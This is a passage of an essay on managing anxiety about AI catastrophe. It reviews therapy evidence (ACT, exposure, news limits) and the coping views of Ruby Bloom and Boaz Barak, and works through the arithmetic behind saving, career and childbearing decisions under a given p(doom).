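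The advice should work better for people who have never looked into the subject. Suppose someone reads Jacob Coxon's post and lies awake thinking the chatbot on her phone could kill everyone next month. If she then learns that Coxon himself said current models couldn't cause extinction, she has corrected a mistake and has good reason to feel better, even if she still thinks the danger by 2035 is considerable.

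An argument should bring lasting relief if it corrects something that was keeping the person afraid and they can then leave the question alone for a while. Some people can't. Suppose an essay convinces a man to lower his estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe from 20% to 12%, and his worry drops from 8 to 4 on a ten-point scale. Later that week he still believes 12%, but his worry is back at 7, so he rereads the essay and feels better for two days.

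He learned something from the first reading. The second gave him no new evidence and no reason to change his estimate, so the relief must have come from something else. Psychologists call this reassurance seeking. Each search brings a little relief, which makes the person more likely to search again the next time they feel afraid. More good arguments won't break this cycle, because the man doesn't doubt the essay and rereads it only to ease his fear.

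Greenberg has a friend who flies regularly but is still terrified of flying. Facing a fear usually weakens it, but this friend constantly checks the weather and cancels if it looks doubtful. He learns only that flying is safe if he checks constantly and the weather is perfect, so he has to keep checking.

Luisa Rodriguez acknowledged that flying is safe and existential risks are not, but she said that following every development in AI doesn't make anyone safer either. Greenberg's rough guess was that at least 97% of the time, an article reminds readers of a danger they already knew about instead of revealing a new one. If so, much of the distress that people blame on AI news comes from being reminded of an estimate they had already made.

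### Accepting the feeling

Acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT) doesn't require people to decide whether a frightening thought is true. They practice noticing it as a thought, for example by telling themselves "I'm having the thought that my children won't grow up", without arguing with it or letting it determine what they do. They allow themselves to feel the emotion that comes with it and turn to something they value.

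*Longitudinal treatment mediation of traditional cognitive behavioral therapy* (Arch, Wolitzky-Taylor and colleagues, 2012) compared ACT with CBT in 67 adults with various anxiety disorders. In both treatments, learning to step back from anxious thoughts helped explain reduced worry and depression and better quality of life. It predicted the fall in worry more strongly in CBT, even though CBT put more effort into testing whether thoughts were true. The researchers didn't track how likely people thought the events they feared were, so the study can't show whether stepping back from thoughts matters more than changing those estimates.

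Online ACT has a modest average benefit. *Internet-delivered cognitive behaviour therapy for affective disorders, anxiety disorders and somatic conditions* lists two analyses that pooled about 20 comparisons each and found reductions in anxiety of 0.24 and 0.30 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, the average person who gets the treatment ends up less anxious than about 60% of those who don't. If the treatment had no effect, that figure would be 50%.

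People with cancer are a closer comparison for people who fear AI, because a therapist can't honestly tell them that the danger is imaginary. *Acceptance and commitment therapy reduces psychological distress in patients with cancer* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) combined 16 randomized trials with a total of 711 participants and concluded that the therapy reduced their distress.

Climate distress is an even closer comparison. A Swedish team developed ClimateCope, an eight-week online CBT program whose materials deliberately avoid questioning how serious climate change is. In a pilot trial with 60 people, those who took the program were 0.79 standard deviations less distressed about the climate than those on a waiting list. They were also less depressed and stressed, and had a better quality of life. These effects are large, but with so few people the true effect on climate distress could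 plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.3 standard deviations. Being on a waiting list can also be discouraging, which would make the program look better than it is.

Lindhe, Berg and colleagues (2024), in *Experiences of undergoing internet-delivered cognitive behavioural therapy for climate change-related distress*, interviewed nine of the participants about a year after treatment. They described relief without a change of estimate. Many said their feelings about climate change were basically the same, but that they handled them differently. One described "a sober concern" where she used to feel "doomsday panic", and said she still knew what the risks were. The nine had volunteered, and their interviewer had helped create the program and been one of its therapists, so they may have been kinder about it than other participants would have been.

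Larger trials are planned. Fleck, Wasmus and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Training for Mental Health Promotion in Young People*, describe one that would test training in acceptance and self-compassion for young people distressed about the climate. Nobody appears to have run a trial of any treatment for distress about AI catastrophe, so we can only guess at the benefits of treatment from these other cases.

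### Facing the fear without checking

In exposure and response prevention, people deliberately face what frightens them without doing what they usually do to feel safe. Therapists use it widely for obsessive-compulsive disorder, and it was the main part of the health-anxiety treatment that Hedman and colleagues studied. A person who fears AI might read a description of a catastrophe and then spend the evening without looking up rebuttals, other people's timelines or the latest p(doom) figures.

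*How Do Patients' Fear Prediction and Fear Experience Impact Exposure-Based Therapy* describes a leading theory that exposure works when something people expect fails to happen. For example, someone who fears elevators rides in one expecting to suffocate, and doesn't. An evening without checking can disprove a person's expectation that the dread will be unbearable or that they will miss something vital, though it can't disprove an AI catastrophe. Those expectations may be what keeps many people checking.

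Limits on news are a milder version of the same idea. Greenberg subscribes to a service that sends him one news story a day, and many days he doesn't think even that one is worth reading. He accepts that people who work on AI need more, and suggests they choose a few sources they trust and ignore the rest. Once they know anything important will reach them, they can stop watching for it. Reading less often may also spare them some of the ups and downs that cancel out over a month.

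In CBS News' *How can people manage anxiety caused by artificial intelligence?* (2026), the therapists Jenny and Justin Matthews gave similar advice to people alarmed by that September's headlines. Justin Matthews encouraged reading about AI out of interest but thought people should resist reading about it because of a worry.

*Worry Postponement From the Metacognitive Perspective* reports some trial evidence that putting worries off until later reduced worry in people with generalized anxiety disorder, compared with a waiting list, but did much less for people with health anxiety. Fear of an AI catastrophe has something in common with both conditions, so it is hard to say which result is the better guide.

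### Meaning and action

The psychologist Maria Ojala has studied how young Swedes cope with climate change. Some play the problem down, some concentrate on what they can do about it, and some look for meaning, for example by remembering that societies have solved hard problems before or by trusting others who are working on this one. In a 2012 study of 12-year-olds, those who concentrated on solving the problem tended to feel worse in daily life, unless they also used meaning-focused coping. In *Maintaining Resilience and Well-Being in the Era of Climate Change*, Cosh, Bartik and colleagues (2025) also link meaning-focused coping to better mental health in young Swedes, but they note that researchers have barely tested treatments based on such findings. The link may exist because cheerful children find it easier to see meaning in things.

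Joining other people to work on a danger could help by giving a person something to do and company, which matters to people whose friends and family find their fear of AI ridiculous. But action can also keep a threat in mind. In one trial of a nature-based program for teenagers, those whose ability to act on climate change increased most also tended to become more anxious about it. Everyone in Greenberg's survey was working on problems they considered important, yet most had trouble switching off.

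Some people refuse relief because they think it would be selfish. One forum commenter reasoned that if someone has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making the critical contribution to AI safety, and success would let them live for a million years, their effort is worth 100 years of life on average. That would easily outweigh a decade of misery. But the misery is only justified if it makes the contribution more likely, and exhausted people often do worse work.

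In the Swedish climate trial, people who took the program felt better and did not differ significantly from those on the waiting list in how much they did for the climate. With 60 participants, the trial could have missed a modest drop in climate action. Still, one woman told Lindhe and colleagues that feeling worse "doesn't mean the climate gets better in any way", and the results are consistent with that.

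### Refusing comfort

Ruby Bloom, who helps run the forum LessWrong, thinks catastrophe is very likely and guesses that the chance of things going well might be 3% or 5%. In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, he compares the feeling to having a loved one with a terminal illness, except that everyone he loves has it. He refuses to make himself feel better by believing something more pleasant. He thinks AI is dangerous largely because too many people believe what is convenient, and he doesn't want to join them.

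Bloom accepts only two ways of changing an unpleasant emotion, making one's beliefs more accurate and changing the world. He rules out self-deception and distractions that make a person worse at dealing with the problem. He has to bear whatever feelings remain, and he thinks people can bear almost any emotion if they stop fighting it. When he doesn't struggle against the feeling, it is more likely to fade into the background for a while. He still enjoys good meals, music and time with his baby daughter, sometimes with doom on his mind. He compares giving up such pleasures to burning one's last $1,000 after a fire has destroyed the other $999,000.

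Bloom's rule against comforting beliefs also applies to pessimistic ones. He notices a temptation to settle on a higher p(doom), because certainty would be easier to live with than doubt and bad news would hurt less if he had no hope left. He tries to resist, since an estimate that is too high is as false as one that is too low.

Bloom is less convincing about attention. He has decided to be someone who looks at the doom, and expects to do so more than is good for him, partly to make up for everyone who never looks. It isn't clear how this helps anyone else. One commenter thought the essay resembled obsessive-compulsive disorder, because Bloom kept explaining doom to himself in slightly different ways, hoping the next insight would finally change how he felt. The commenter suggested that he privately spend a few minutes arguing that p(doom) is close to zero, to practice facing a thought he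 avoids. Bloom himself recommends exposure and response prevention for people who can't think about anything but doom.

Reading less news is compatible with his principles, provided a person doesn't miss anything they would have acted on. Someone who reads about AI once a week can believe in the danger as firmly as someone who reads about it every hour.

### Living for the outcomes one can affect

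Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, addressed *You will be OK* to worried young readers of the same forum. He argues that if there is a probability X of doom that they can't influence, they should concentrate on the remaining 1 − X. Where they have some influence, they should take sensible precautions and then stop thinking about it, as people do when they put on a seatbelt. He points out that a generation of Americans and Russians went about their lives under the threat of nuclear war.

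There is a good argument behind this. Suppose a plan is worth *v* to someone if there is no catastrophe, and that if there is one, they get *d* whatever they had planned. The plan's expected value is

X × *d* + (1 − X) × *v*.

Only *v* depends on the plan, so the best plan is the same at every X below 100%. If retraining as a nurse is worth 8 without a catastrophe, staying in an office job is worth 6, and either is worth 0 with one, then nursing has the higher expected value both when X is 10% (7.2 against 5.4) and when X is 60% (3.2 against 2.4). This person can choose without first estimating their p(doom).

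Many commenters objected to the title, since nobody can promise that readers will be OK. In January 2026 Barak added that he meant both that a good outcome is the most likely one and that people should live day to day as if they will be fine. The prediction doesn't justify the advice. As one commenter noted, people avoid smoking even though most smokers, as he understood it, don't die of lung cancer. Barak agreed about risks people can reduce. For a risk they can't reduce, his advice is sound because worrying achieves nothing, however likely the bad outcome is.

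A reader who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised a more serious objection, writing that the uncertainty "is not a comfort; it's the heart of the problem". Even without a catastrophe, AI might eliminate most careers in ten years or hardly any, and a young person without savings can't prepare for both. The experts they would normally trust contradict each other. Barak accepted that he had addressed only part of what people fear. A would-be nurse who concentrates on the 1 − X can ignore extinction, but she still doesn't know whether hospitals will be hiring.

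Barak and Bloom disagree about the odds of catastrophe and how much attention to give the danger, but they give much the same advice for daily life, which is to see friends, do useful work and enjoy what one can. Anyone who finds one of them too cheerful or too bleak can follow that advice without adopting his estimate.

### Saving for a future that may not come

Retirement saving is an important exception to Barak's argument. Money spent this year brings some enjoyment whether or not there is a catastrophe later, while money in a pension is useful only if its owner lives to spend it. A higher p(doom) is therefore a reason to save somewhat less, but people can easily overestimate how much less.

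Suppose £1,000 saved now would become £4,000 by retirement. If there is a 30% chance that the money will be worthless by then, its expected value is 0.7 × £4,000 = £2,800, which is £1,200 less than it would be without that risk but still almost three times the amount saved. The expected value falls below £1,000 only if the chance exceeds 75%.

Economists often assume that each doubling of what people spend adds the same amount to their satisfaction. On that assumption, someone who would otherwise save £500 of a £1,000 windfall for old age should save about £410 if there is a 30% chance that the savings will be useless. Even if the chance is 90%, they should save about £90, because being old and penniless would be much worse than having a little less now.

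The 30% also has to be the chance that money is worthless by the time the person retires. A 30% chance of catastrophe this century means a lower chance by 2050. AI could also make savings more valuable, for example if it leaves someone unemployed at 50.

Giving up on saving can harm a person long after they have changed their mind. If a woman stops paying £200 a month into her pension for ten years, and each pound would have grown to four by retirement, she will retire £96,000 poorer. She could be short of money for 30 years, even if her distress about AI lasted a year or two.

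### Careers and children

Most people who follow AI will change their estimates again, so they have reason to prefer choices they would still accept afterwards. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% can ask how a decision would look if, five years from now, her estimate were 5% or 50%. If she would be content with it in both cases, she can make it now and stop looking to the debate for guidance.

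One member of the effective altruism community described what can happen without that margin. Around 2020, they left a job they loved, working with children, after a reading group and a fellowship convinced them that the movement needed them. They were unhappy and unproductive for years. When they tried to go back, they found they could no longer do the old job as well, and the family support they had counted on wasn't available. They said they would pay about a third of their net worth to undo the change, and wished people had encouraged them to try a project on the side before giving anything up. They didn't say AI was the reason they left, but someone who changes careers because of their p(doom) runs the same risk.

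A person can learn from a trial period of this kind whether the work suits them, which they can't learn from a better estimate of the risk. They might also ask whether the new job would still seem worthwhile if the danger turned out to be much smaller. Someone who learns to test software for security flaws would have useful skills either way, at least while employers need people to do it.

Having children is harder to treat this way, because the decision can't be undone after a six-month trial. Rodriguez said some people working on these problems are wondering whether to delay having children or not have any, since the next few years could be the most important of their careers. Others feel it would be wrong to bring a child into so much danger. Bloom, who became a father while expecting catastrophe, is pained that he can't promise his daughter an adolescence. His wife wrote to her that they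 could at least offer "a good childhood".

It may help people deciding whether to have a child to work out what their estimate implies for that child. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, spread evenly over the next 40 years, thinks a child born today has about a 91% chance of reaching 18 without one. Whether that is high enough depends on their values, and two people with the same estimate can reasonably decide differently. But lowering the estimate from 20% to 15% raises that chance only to about 93%, so few people should find that their decision depends on the next argument they read.

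Putting off a decision until the debate settles can also lead to regret. A woman of 37 who postpones having a child until she is sure about AI may still be unsure at 43, when it may be too late. If she wanted a child and her estimate of the risk later falls, she could grieve for much longer than she was afraid of AI.

### When to get professional help

Many people are frightened by AI for a few days after reading something alarming, and they don't usually need treatment. Jenny Matthews told CBS News that concern becomes a problem when it consumes a person's daily life. Signs include sleeping badly for weeks, being unable to work or study, withdrawing from friends, having panic attacks, drinking to stop thinking about AI, or being unable to stop checking the news. A doctor or therapist can help with all of these, and people don't need a diagnosable disorder to ask.

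A therapist doesn't have to share the client's p(doom), but treating the fear as obviously irrational can make things worse, as it did for the woman whose therapist did so. People can ask at the first session whether the therapist is willing to work on the distress without trying to settle how dangerous AI is. If the first attempt doesn't help, another therapist or method might. *Investigating dysfunctional cognition change as a putative mechanism of CBT* notes that about half of the young people who receive CBT for anxiety and related disorders don't get enough relief.

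Anyone who is thinking about suicide should contact a crisis line or emergency services straight away, whatever they believe about AI.
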